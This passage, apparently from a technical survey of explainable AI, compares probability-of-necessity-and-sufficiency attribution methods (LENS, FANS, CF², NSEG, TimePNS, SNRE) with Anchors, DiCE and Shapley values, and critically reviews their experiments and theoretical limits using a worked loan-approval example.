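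Testing hundreds of sets at a fixed α makes it more likely that an insufficient set will pass by chance. Watson and colleagues note that standard corrections for multiple testing can be added, which makes the search more conservative and changes the sense in which it is optimal.

### Comparison with SHAP

Watson and colleagues tested LENS against SHAP on 50 customers from German Credit and 25 emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection of spam and legitimate messages. For each k from one to nine, they compared the k features that SHAP ranked highest with the best set of k features that LENS could find. The LENS sets had higher LENS sufficiency at every size, and Watson and colleagues conclude that LENS gives more informative explanations than SHAP for the same number of features.

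However, they scored LENS on the quantity it optimises. If a method tries every set of k features and picks the one with the highest LENS sufficiency, no other set of that size can score higher, apart from sampling error. The experiment shows that SHAP's top features are often not the best set for reproducing a prediction, which is useful to know because people read SHAP rankings as if they were. It does not test whether the LENS sets are better for any other purpose, or whether they help people understand a model.

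### Comparison with Anchors

The closest earlier method is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which explains a prediction with a rule that the case satisfies and under which the prediction nearly always stays the same when other features vary. Ribeiro and colleagues call these rules local "sufficient" conditions. Watson and colleagues show that an anchor's precision is its LENS sufficiency when both methods sample from the same distribution.

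Among rules that are precise enough, Anchors looks for the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of all cases that the rule applies to. LENS necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that the rule applies to. The rule "high income and savings" applies to a quarter of all applicants (its coverage) and two thirds of approved applicants (its LENS necessity). The rule "high income and a guarantor" has the same precision and coverage. Anchors returns only one rule, so an applicant shown the savings rule would not learn that a guarantor would have been equally good.

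In a test on 100 German Credit customers, LENS and Anchors had to find explanations with a precision of at least 0.9. LENS always did, while Anchors missed the threshold for 14% of customers. Watson and colleagues say this "vividly demonstrates the benefits" of their guarantee.

The difference is partly due to a setting in Anchors, which searches by sampling and lets the user choose an acceptable probability of failure (0.1 by default). A method with exactly that failure probability would have about a one-in-eight chance of failing 14 or more times in 100, so the result is compatible with Anchors' guarantee. In an appendix, Watson and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter setting might give results comparable to those of LENS, though they expect most practitioners to keep the default.

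In a user study of Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who saw anchors could predict a model's behaviour on new cases with less effort and higher precision than people who saw linear explanations or none. LENS lacks this kind of evidence, and Watson and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### Comparison with counterfactual search

In explainable AI, a counterfactual explanation is usually a similar case that receives a different prediction. This sense of "counterfactual" is looser than Pearl's because it does not require a causal model. Watson and colleagues express the search for such cases as finding the lowest-cost factor whose LENS sufficiency for the other outcome reaches the threshold. LEWIS's optimisation problem for recourse has the same form but uses Pearl's PS and a causal diagram.

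The LENS paper compares LENS with DiCE, which offers each person several counterfactual cases, on 50 people from the Adult dataset. DiCE counts two suggestions as different if they involve different values, so it might list "age 91 and retired" and "age 44 and a teacher" as separate suggestions. LENS treats both as changes to age and occupation and reports only the lowest-cost one. For the vast majority of people, the changes LENS proposed had a lower average cost than DiCE's. None of DiCE's suggestions was both new and preferable to those LENS had listed.

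One case in the appendix shows why average cost is a poor summary. For a 42-year-old unmarried government employee who had finished high school, DiCE made five suggestions, with costs between 3.2 and 11.6. Each involved changing education and at least one other feature. LENS found that changing either education or marital status alone was enough, at a cost of 1 each. Its other three suggestions had to avoid both features, since LENS skips larger sets that contain a lower-cost sufficient one, and they cost between 12.2 and 19.3. The average was therefore higher for LENS (9.2) than for DiCE (6.8), even though the two best LENS suggestions cost much less than any from DiCE.

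The same case shows how much LENS depends on the costs the user supplies. A cost of 1 for a change of marital status measures the distance between two database entries, but few people would consider getting married an easy way to change a prediction about their income. LENS lets the user rank such changes last or leave them out, but the user has to identify them.

### The number of subsets

A model with d features has 2^d feature subsets. The nine features of German Credit have 512 subsets, which is manageable, but 30 features have more than a billion. If each subset needs at least 29 samples to pass the test at a threshold of 0.9, testing every subset takes about 15,000 model runs for nine features and more than 30 billion for 30 features.

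Watson and colleagues reply that the search is this hard only in the worst case. Once LENS has accepted a small set, it can skip every larger set that contains it, and a user willing to add features one at a time can shorten the search much further. How much skipping helps depends on the model. If a lender approved only applicants with all nine entries favourable, no set of fewer than nine entries would pass, and LENS would have to test all 512 sets.

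They also argue that long explanations would be of little use even if computers could find them. They cite Miller's review as evidence of a near consensus among philosophers and social scientists that simpler explanations are better, other things being equal. They add that people struggle to keep more than seven items in mind.

This is a good reason to prefer short explanations, but how long the search takes depends on the number of features available. A model with 100 features might have a simple explanation that involves only two, but LENS would still have to find it. The argument does justify a maximum set size. With at most three features per set, 100 features give about 167,000 sets to test, which is a large but manageable number. LENS would then be complete only for explanations up to that size, and would return nothing if every sufficient set were larger.

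They also suggest describing the data with fewer, more meaningful features. In the SpamAssassin experiments, they divided each email into features such as the sender, recipient, subject line and first sentence. LENS then searched for the smallest changes that would get spam past the filter. In one case it was enough to replace the sender and recipient, and in others the sender and first sentence. A search over individual words would have been far larger, and its results harder to read.

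Choosing such features takes judgement, and a reviewer of the journal article worried that an unrestricted list of factors could produce explanations that are not sensible. Watson and colleagues answered that irrelevant factors should get low scores, and that people usually query a model with some hypotheses in mind.

When the outcome is common, an irrelevant factor can pass LENS's sufficiency threshold. If a lender approves 95% of applications, the factor "submitted on a Tuesday" has a LENS sufficiency of about 0.95 and passes a threshold of 0.9. The user can prevent this by putting the empty condition, which every sample satisfies, at the top of the list of candidates. LENS then accepts the empty condition and skips the more specific ones, which correctly indicates that approval needs no special explanation in this context.

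Some data, such as images, have no obvious division into meaningful parts. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that LENS cannot be applied to images without substantial preprocessing. They think that if data cannot be reduced to a modest number of intelligible features, any method that explains a model after training is unlikely to help much.

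## Estimating the probabilities by perturbing images, graphs and time series

LENS can test all 512 subsets of the nine features in German Credit. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and therefore 2^784 subsets, which is too many to test. For images, graphs and long time series, researchers instead estimate the probabilities from a sample of altered inputs and improve one candidate subset step by step.

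### Few draws meet the condition

An estimate of PN can use only cases in which both the feature value and the outcome occurred. If a fraction p of all cases qualify, n random draws yield about np of them. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability q, is then √(q(1 − q)/(np)). With 10,000 draws, p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, about 100 cases remain and the standard error is 0.05, so an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 250,000 draws.

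For the PN of savings in the loan example, a quarter of applicants qualify, so 10,000 draws are plenty. The individual reading needs more draws because it also fixes the applicant's other entries. On a form with 20 yes-or-no entries, all set by fair coin flips, only one applicant in about 500,000 would match a given person on the other 19, so 10,000 draws would probably include no match.

Someone who can query the model can edit the person's own application instead of waiting for a matching one. PNS is also easier to estimate because it has no condition, so she can use every application she draws. If she runs both versions of 10,000 applications, the standard error is at most 0.005. Matches become hard to find again when an estimate is supposed to describe cases similar to the one in question, because hardly any two images are similar in all their pixels.

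A common remedy is to keep every draw but give more weight to those that nearly meet the condition, though this adds no information. If one of 10,000 draws has a weight of 1 and the others each have a weight of 0.0001, the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about four.

### FANS treats perturbation as the cause

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency*, built a method called FANS that combines this kind of weighting with Pearl's probabilities. In the loan example, the cause is a feature value and the effect is a decision. In FANS, the cause is the act of perturbing a subset S of the features, which replaces some of their values with baseline ones. The effect is that the model's output moves by more than a threshold c. The inputs come from a neighbourhood of the target, which is the input that the investigator wants to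 explain. The conditional probabilities become:

- PN: among inputs where perturbing S changed the output, the probability that perturbing the other features instead would have left it unchanged
- PS: among inputs where perturbing the other features left the output unchanged, the probability that perturbing S would have changed it

These names are the reverse of those for feature values, because a value is necessary for a prediction when removing the value is sufficient to change the prediction. A high PS in FANS is therefore evidence that the features in S were necessary for the prediction, and a high PN is evidence that they were sufficient.

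Perturbing "the other features instead" is an approximation. Chen and colleagues define the opposite of perturbing S as any different perturbation, of any other subset in any other neighbourhood. There are too many of these to try, so they perturb only the complement of S. If they left the input unperturbed instead, the output would never change and PN would always be 1. Perturbing the complement tests whether S can maintain the prediction on its own, but it also makes the score of S depend on how the output changes when all the other features are perturbed.

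In this example, the neighbourhood of the applicant with all three features contains only her own form, and the baseline is 0. FANS perturbs each feature in the chosen set with probability 1/2.

| S | PS (perturbing S loses the loan) | PN (perturbing the rest keeps it) | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Savings | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Savings and guarantor | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
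| Income and savings | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 5/8 | 1 | 5/8 |

For income, PN is 3/4 because the applicant keeps the loan unless the coin flips remove both her savings and her guarantor. PNS follows from the identity that links the three probabilities. With a single input, PNS equals the product of PS and PN because the coin flips for S are independent of those for the other inputs.

Chen and colleagues argue that PNS corrects a fault in methods that use PN or PS alone, and they count LEWIS among these, although it computes PNS too. Fuel, oxygen and heat together cause burning, and adding the fact that the ice cream has sold out leaves the set just as sufficient. PNS rejects oxygen alone, which a test of necessity would accept, as in Pearl's example of the fire. But it does not reject the ice cream, because the larger set is exactly as necessary and sufficient as the smaller one. In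 the table, the full form even has the highest score. Excluding irrelevant features requires a preference for small sets, which LENS has and the FANS score lacks.

### The factual and intervention stages

FANS follows Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals. To estimate PS, it does the following:

1. Weight every observed input by how closely it matches the target on the features outside S, and by how little its output moves when those features are perturbed.
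2. Draw inputs at random in proportion to these weights. Chen and colleagues call the work up to this point the factual stage, because it selects inputs that fit the condition of PS.
3. Perturb S repeatedly in each drawn input, and count how often the output moves by more than c. This is the intervention stage.

For PN, the roles of S and the other features are exchanged, and the weights favour inputs whose output moves a lot.

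In their experiments, Chen and colleagues drew a single input in the second step and perturbed it 50 times. This measures that input's response fairly well but doesn't show how it differs from its neighbours. If half the eligible inputs always respond and half never do, the true probability is 0.5, but an estimate from a single input is 0 or 1. The search over subsets runs for up to 50 rounds on images and 30 on graphs, which would average out some of this error if each round draws a new input.

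Chen and colleagues estimate the weights in the PNS identity by adding up the similarity weights of all observed inputs, without dividing by the number of inputs. The sums can exceed 1, so the final score can rank subsets but is not a probability.

### Choosing the neighbourhood and the threshold

The FANS score is defined as the largest PNS over all neighbourhood widths b and thresholds c. Chen and colleagues set b and c by rules of thumb instead of searching for this maximum, and they acknowledge this choice as the method's main limitation.

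Scott's rule, a formula for smoothing data, gives the width as b = 1.06 × n^(−1/(4+d)), for n observed inputs with d features. (The printed version lacks the minus sign, but the reported widths fit the formula with it.) For MNIST, b is about 1.05, and using a million pictures instead of a hundred would reduce it only from 1.054 to 1.042.

How wide a neighbourhood 1.05 gives depends on the size of the subset. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and distance is Euclidean, two digits that differ completely in 100 of the compared pixels are a distance of 10 apart, and the weight is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. For large subsets, the resampling step will therefore nearly always return the closest picture available. Chen and colleagues found that their results barely changed with b over the range they tried.

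To set c, they add a tiny amount of random noise to the observed inputs and take the largest resulting change in output. Only larger changes count as real. The thresholds were about 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, but below 0.00001 for all three graph datasets, so a shift in the fifth decimal place could count as a changed prediction on the graphs.

The search for the best subset S uses gradients. Each feature gets a number between 0 and 1 for its degree of membership in S, and the computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to raise the score. Counting changes above c gives a step function, which has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues replace the count with 1 − exp(−|change|). A change of 0.1 then contributes about 0.1, and a change of 1 contributes 0.63. Larger changes therefore add more to the score, whereas PNS as defined counts all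 changes above c equally.

This search needs access to the model's gradients, whereas LENS only has to query the model. It is also not guaranteed to find the best subset. But it is quick. In 100 seconds, FANS explained about 450 CIFAR10 images, compared with about 350 for LIME.

### A Shapley value of zero

Chen and colleagues motivate FANS with a model that predicts 1 if x₁ − x₂ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. A third feature, x₃, has no effect. The target is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). In every mixture of the two, x₁ − x₂ is −1, 0 or 1, so the prediction is always 0, which makes every Shapley value 0 as well. They consider this misleading, because x₁ and x₃ look equally unimportant although, of the two, only x₁ can affect the prediction.

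The zeros are correct. With this baseline, Shapley values divide up the difference between the predictions for (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and that difference is zero. Pearl's PN for this input alone is also zero, since changing x₁ from 1 to 0 would not have changed the prediction. Whether x₁ could matter for another input, or with another replacement value, is a broader question.

Shapley values can also be used to answer the broader question. If the reference is (2, 0, 0), for which the model predicts 1, the Shapley values of the target's features are −1/2, −1/2 and 0, so they distinguish x₃ from the other two.

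FANS separates x₁ from x₃ by using other inputs. Its neighbourhood for x₁ restricts only x₁, so it can include (1, −1, 1), for which the model predicts 1. Replacing x₁ with 0 changes that prediction, while replacing x₃ does not. But the Shapley values for (1, −1, 1) against the original baseline are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so they separate the features just as well. FANS would also give x₁ a score of 0 if it were tested on the target alone. The example is a good reason to examine several inputs near the target, but it does not show that PNS summarises them better than a Shapley value does.

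### Scores on six datasets

Chen and colleagues compared FANS with other methods on three image datasets and three graph datasets. A graph is a network of nodes joined by edges, such as papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies nodes or whole graphs by combining information from connected nodes. The other methods tested on graphs included CF², from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022), and NSEG, from *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022).

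On images, FANS had the best results on most measures, though its margins varied widely. One test removes parts of an image in order of importance and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls. FANS scored 74.5 on MNIST, against 73.3 for the next best method, and 63.6 on CIFAR10, against 63.5. Its explanations were also the most stable under small changes to the image on those two datasets, but not on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

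The graph results include two fidelity measures. The first is the share of predictions that change when the high-scoring features are removed, so higher is better. FANS reached 0.70 on BACommunity, 0.76 on Citeseer and 0.43 on Pubmed, compared with 0.67, 0.52 and 0.38 for the best competitors. The second is the share of predictions that change when only those features are kept, so lower is better. FANS scored 0 on all three datasets.

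These fidelity measures are almost the same as what FANS optimises. FANS searches for a subset of features that changes the output when removed and preserves it when kept alone, and on graphs both the search and the measures remove features by setting them to zero. The results show that the search works despite its approximations, but they cannot show that necessity and sufficiency are the right criteria, because the measures put methods based on other criteria at a disadvantage. The LENS comparison with SHAP had the same weakness.

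Only BACommunity has ground-truth explanations. It is an artificial network in which researchers planted small house-shaped patterns that determine the classes of the nodes. Recall@12 is the share of the planted pattern that appears among an explanation's 12 highest-ranked items. FANS came third of eleven methods:

| Method | Changed by removal | Changed by keeping only these | Recall@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
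| CF² | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| PGExplainer | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| FANS | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| NSEG | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The top three differ only slightly, and the published table gives no margins of error. The planted pattern is also an imperfect ground truth, because a trained model may rely on something else. Still, CF-GNNExplainer did slightly better than CF² on the removal test while recovering less than a third as much of the pattern, so the removal test is a poor substitute for ground truth here.

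### Subgraphs as explanations

The other estimators differ from FANS mainly in what they treat as the cause and what they condition on. The two from 2026 are TimePNS, which *Beyond Sufficiency* introduces for time series, and SNRE, the method of *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*.

| Method | Cause | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANS | Perturbing S in an input near the target | The output moves by more than c | The result of perturbing S, or of perturbing the rest |
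| CF² | Keeping or removing a subgraph | The predicted class stays or changes | None |
| NSEG | Choosing a set of edges and node features | The model's prediction | None |
| TimePNS | Keeping or removing stretches of a series | The predicted class stays or changes | The result of the opposite operation |
| SNRE | Placing the input inside or outside a region | The output falls inside or outside a region | None |

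CF² looks for the smallest subgraph that passes two tests. The model must make the same prediction from the subgraph alone (sufficiency) and a different prediction from the rest of the graph (necessity). The search uses gradients, as in FANS, but adds an explicit penalty for size. Users can weight the two tests differently, and Tan and colleagues gave slightly more weight to sufficiency.

They illustrate the need for both tests with molecules that a model classifies as mutagenic (liable to cause mutations). The molecules are mutagenic because they contain a nitrobenzene group, a ring of carbon atoms with a nitro group attached. A search for sufficiency alone returns this group plus some irrelevant bonds from other rings. A search for necessity alone returns only three bonds, because breaking them is enough to change the prediction.

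Tan and colleagues define PS and PN as the shares of graphs whose explanations pass the sufficiency and necessity tests, respectively. Unlike Pearl's probabilities, these shares are unconditional, and they evaluate a method's explanations across a dataset instead of scoring a particular feature. On the molecules with known explanations, CF² had a PN of 97% and a PS of 100%. CF-GNNExplainer, which searches only for necessity, had a PN of 96% and a PS of 7%, while GNNExplainer, which searches only for sufficiency, had a PN of 72% and a PS of 97%.

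CF² has the same advantage here as FANS has on the fidelity measures, but Tan and colleagues also checked their scores against ground truth. They combined PN and PS by taking their harmonic mean. On three datasets, the combined score ranked the methods in the same order as F₁, a standard measure of agreement with the true explanation. They conclude that one can trust the combined score where no ground truth exists.

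That is encouraging, but they compared only four methods, and two unrelated rankings of four items agree completely one time in 24. The FANS experiments compared eleven. Combining their two fidelity measures on BACommunity in the same way gives a score whose rank correlation with Recall@12 is only about 0.34. CF² ranks first on recall but eighth on the combined score. The datasets and the measures of agreement are not identical, but a high combined score evidently does not guarantee that an explanation has found the planted pattern.

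NSEG applies PNS itself to a set of edges and node features. Since PNS cannot be identified without monotonicity, Cai, Zhu and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it, which they estimate with a structural causal model of the graph neural network. A lower bound never exceeds PNS, but it can rank candidates wrongly. In the loan example, Tian and Pearl's lower bound for savings is 1/4 under both f and g, although the true PNS under g is 1/2. A search that relied on that bound would undervalue features that help some applicants and harm others.

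Chen and colleagues reply that the bound is unnecessary, because an investigator can observe how the model responds to any perturbation. This is correct for a deterministic model whose features can be edited separately. But their method, FANS, also uses approximations, so its estimate is not necessarily closer to the true PNS than NSEG's. Neither method's estimates have been compared with exact values on a model small enough to enumerate.

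### Necessity in time series

*Beyond Sufficiency* notes that explanations of time series usually aim only at sufficiency. Its example is a classifier that detects heart attacks from an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity through several leads. The decisive sign is a raised segment in some leads, and a matching dip often appears in the opposite leads. According to the paper, either sign alone preserves the prediction, but only removing the raised segment changes it.

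These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the dip alone were enough, we would expect the model to keep its prediction when the raised segment is removed and the dip remains, just as the applicant keeps her loan without savings if she has a guarantor. Both claims can hold only if something else in the recording counts against the diagnosis. If the two signs are interchangeable, neither is necessary, so searching for necessary features gives no basis for choosing between them.

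In TimePNS, PS is the probability that keeping only the parts selected by the mask preserves the prediction, given that removing them changes it. PN is the probability that removing them changes the prediction, given that keeping only them preserves it. These outcomes are random because the replacement values are drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each time step. If the draws for keeping and removing are independent, the conditions have no effect, so PS is how often keeping only the selected parts preserves the prediction, and PN is how often removing them changes it.

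Optimising PNS directly would take too much computation, so TimePNS works in two stages. The first learns a mask that preserves the prediction, along with a model of hidden factors that drive the series and influence one another over time. The second sets one hidden factor at one moment to a reference value, computes how later moments change while holding the inferred noise fixed, and converts the result back into a series for the classifier. This is closer to Pearl's procedure than replacing a stretch of the recording, because later values can respond to the change, but the estimate then depends on whether the learned factors are right.

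The second stage then measures how much the probability of the original class falls, and uses this "soft" PN to refine the mask. Soft PN is not a probability of necessity, because it doesn't measure whether the prediction changes. If the classifier's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the soft PN is 0.39 even though the predicted class is the same. With two classes, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the prediction, but the soft PN is only 0.02.

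On three synthetic datasets, TimePNS was best at ranking the relevant positions above the irrelevant ones. It scored 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83 for the best competitor on each. This is better evidence than a removal test because the researchers who generated the data specified which positions mattered. However, another method recovered more of the relevant positions on every dataset.

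On real data, the evaluation again keeps or removes time steps. For one epilepsy recording, removing the half of the time steps that an earlier method, TimeX, ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, while removing the half that TimePNS ranked highest lowered it by 0.74. TimeX's selection was enough to preserve the prediction, but so were the remaining time steps, and a test of sufficiency alone cannot detect this redundancy.

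### Regions instead of features

SNRE explains a model using a region A of possible inputs and a region B of possible outputs. Ideally, inputs inside A produce outputs in B, and inputs outside A do not. For the loan classifier, A could be all applications with a high income and either savings or a guarantor, and B could be approval. The explanation then describes the model's general behaviour rather than its decision about a particular applicant.

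*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* defines PNS for an input region A and an output region B by drawing one input from inside A and, independently, another from outside it. PNS is the probability that the first output falls in B and the second does not. Because the draws are independent, this equals the product of the two separate probabilities, which can differ from Pearl's PNS. If A is "has savings", the product is 3/8, the same value that results from assuming independent potential outcomes, whereas Pearl's PNS is 1/4.

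The version that SNRE optimises avoids this discrepancy. It computes the product with the remaining features held fixed, then averages over those features. For savings, the product is 1 for applicants with a high income and no guarantor and 0 for everyone else, so the average is 1/4.

The paper also shows that with only one input from each side, clearly wrong regions could receive high scores, and the correct region stood out only with larger samples. Suppose that a useless region passes each test half of the time, so that its true PNS is 1/4. With one draw per side, the estimate is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so a search over hundreds of useless regions would find dozens with a perfect score. Any method that picks the subset or region with the highest estimate has this problem, including FANS with its single resampled input.

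On unseen test cases, SNRE had the highest PNS on all four real datasets. On German Credit it reached 0.75, compared with 0.55 for FANS, 0.51 for LENS and 0.46 for LEWIS. On Mushroom, where the task is to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms, SNRE reached 0.99, compared with 0.38 for FANS, 0.25 for LENS and 0.50 for LEWIS.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the attribution methods, because only SNRE optimises regional PNS. The others return features or scores instead of regions, so the researchers had to convert their output. For each selected feature, they took the range around its average among cases with the target prediction, and used the resulting box as A.

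This conversion can lose a lot of information. If a region has nothing to do with the model's output, the shares that pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity add up to 1, because being inside or outside makes no difference. On Mushroom, the boxes made from LENS's results scored 0.52 and 0.48, so they were no better than arbitrary regions. This is unsurprising, because the features are categories such as odour and a box treats them as quantities. SNRE's lead is smaller over methods that produce rules or regions themselves, which is a fairer comparison. The best of these methods reached a PNS of 0.97 on Mushroom and 0.72 on German Credit.

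## What necessity and sufficiency show that a Shapley value does not

Two hypothetical lenders ask only about savings (B) and a guarantor (C). The strict lender requires both ("B and C"), while the lenient lender accepts either ("B or C"). Each lends to an applicant who has both and refuses one who has neither.

If the applicant with nothing serves as the reference, the Shapley value of savings is 1/2 at both lenders. At the strict lender, savings add nothing to the prediction when they join first and 1 when they join after the guarantor. At the lenient lender, they add 1 when they join first and nothing when they join second. The guarantor plays the same part as savings in both rules, so its Shapley value is also 1/2. But the two lenders react differently to changes in savings:

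| | Strict (B and C) | Lenient (B or C) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings removed from the full application | Refused | Approved |
| Savings added to an empty application | Refused | Approved |
| Shapley value of savings | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each feature is necessary but not sufficient on its own at the strict lender, and sufficient on its own but not necessary at the lenient one. An applicant who is thinking of spending her savings needs to know which kind of lender she has, and she can't tell from the Shapley values.

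With two features and a single reference case, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its gain when it joins first, which shows whether it suffices alone, and its gain when it joins last, which shows whether it is necessary. A feature that is sufficient but not necessary therefore gets the same value, 1/2, as one that is necessary but not sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends this link to sets of features. It proves that when the only two players are a chosen set and all the other features, a set that is close to both sufficient and necessary must have a high Shapley value.

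Drawing the replacement values by tossing fair coins would make the Shapley values differ between the lenders, with each feature getting 3/8 at the strict lender and 1/8 at the lenient one. Approval is rarer at the strict lender, so the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average one is larger there. The two features still share that gap equally at each lender. When all four applications are equally common, PNS for savings is 1/2 at both lenders, so it does not distinguish them. PN and PS for savings do, because they are 1 and 1/2 at the strict lender, and 1/2 and 1 at the lenient one.

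### A Shapley value as an average gain in sufficiency

For larger models, the value function v(S) links Shapley values to sufficiency. Watson and colleagues prove that v(S) is the LENS sufficiency of holding the features in S fixed. Each difference in the Shapley formula is therefore a gain in sufficiency, and a feature's Shapley value is its average gain over all the sets it could join.

The lender applies the rule A and (B or C) to the applicant with a high income, savings and a guarantor. Fair coin flips set the value of each feature that is not held fixed.

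| Features already held | Weight | Gain from income | Gain from savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Income | 1/6 | – | 1/4 |
| Savings | 1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| Guarantor | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both other features | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | | 0.458 | 0.083 |

The guarantor gets the same value as savings, and the three values sum to 0.625, the difference between the model's prediction of 1 for her and the average prediction of 0.375.

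The row for "None" measures how much a feature achieves by itself. The row for "Both other features" is a diluted measure of necessity. If we hold her savings and guarantor fixed and redraw her income, it is low half of the time, and she then always loses the loan, so the gain is 1/2. The rows in between describe applications that mix her values with random ones. A Shapley value therefore reflects both necessity and sufficiency, but it adds them together, and a reader who sees only the total cannot separate them.

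Watson and colleagues consider this averaging a weakness because it includes many sets that explain nothing, whereas LENS reports the few that suffice. They cite Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), who observe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that no standard way exists to turn Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves. Developers therefore rely on their own ideas of what the numbers mean.

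### What the applicant's three numbers leave out

The Shapley values are 0.458 for income and 0.083 each for savings and the guarantor, which suggests that income matters most to the applicant's loan. These values do not show that she needs a high income, or that her savings and her guarantor can replace each other.

A different model can produce the same Shapley values. Suppose another lender starts each score at −1/4 and adds 11/12 for a high income, 1/6 for savings and 1/6 for a guarantor. The applicant scores 1, the average score is 3/8, and the Shapley values are again 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083. In this model, losing her savings lowers her score by 1/6 whether or not she has a guarantor. In the original classifier, losing them changes nothing if she has a guarantor, but she loses the loan if she has none.

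The Shapley values are more informative if the reader knows that the model answers only yes or no. Of the 128 such rules on three yes-or-no features that approve this applicant, only "A and (B or C)" gives her these values when the reference distribution sets each feature by an independent fair coin flip. Someone who knew that distribution could recover the rule by trying all 128, but few people read an explanation that way, and with ten features the number of rules has more than 300 digits.

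A feature's Shapley value does change when the feature becomes necessary, but no particular value marks the point at which this happens. If the applicant had savings but no guarantor, she would need both her income and her savings to keep the loan, so each would have a PN of 1. The Shapley value of savings would rise from 0.083 to 0.292, while that of income would be 0.417, because income contributes more than savings in the partly random applications.

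### What additive attributions cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference distribution. They call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference to the input.

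Suppose a credit score depends only on income. The reference applicant earns $20,000 and scores 0.3, and the applicant being explained earns $60,000 and scores 0.8. Any complete method must give her income an attribution of 0.5. The attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at $60,000 or peaked at $50,000 and is now falling, so it doesn't show whether earning a little more would raise or lower her score.

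The theorem generalizes this example. A user sees one feature's attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls with the feature. If the theorem's conditions hold, the user can do no better than guess. A test that recognises every rising model with probability at least 0.9 must also mistake some falling model for a rising one with probability at least 0.9.

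Two conditions must hold. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and the reference distribution must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with almost any simple shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

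The theorem does not cover the loan classifier, whose features have only two values, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few values. It is also a worst-case result, showing only that some pair of models would mislead the user, and a model trained on real data might not resemble either. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training could give models extra structure that makes attributions more informative than the theorem suggests.

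They therefore also examined average performance. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials with randomly drawn coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. The gradient and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

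These results matter because people read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. That conclusion needs evidence other than the Shapley values.

Replacing the Shapley value with PN would not necessarily help. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.7 and the contrast value for income is 20,000 dollars. The PN of the applicant's income is then 1 whether her score is rising or falling at 60,000, so it doesn't show how a small raise would affect her score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model repeatedly. For a small raise, that means submitting her application with an income of 65,000. PN and PS have the advantage that such a comparison is part of their definition,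 but they apply only to the comparison the investigator chose.

Kumar and colleagues raise another problem, which affects Shapley values that draw replacements from applicants who share the values held fixed. With fair coins and one savings entry on the strict lender's form, savings and the guarantor each have a Shapley value of 0.375. If the form has two savings entries that always match, the guarantor's value rises to 0.417 and each savings entry gets 0.167, or 0.333 together. The lender makes the same decisions about real applicants with either form. The guarantor's PN is 1 in both cases, and so is that of savings, provided that both entries change when an applicant's savings do.

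### Irrelevant features with nonzero scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with minimal sufficient sets, assuming that all inputs are equally likely. LENS would return these sets at a threshold of 1, where holding a set's features fixed must guarantee the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise.

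One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples is the loan rule A and (B or C) in different notation. The applicant has a low income, no savings and a guarantor, and the lender refuses her. Her low income guarantees the refusal, so it is the only relevant feature. But the Shapley values are −0.417 for income, −0.042 for savings and +0.083 for the guarantor. They consider the last two values misleading, since neither feature is needed to keep the refusal or to reverse it.

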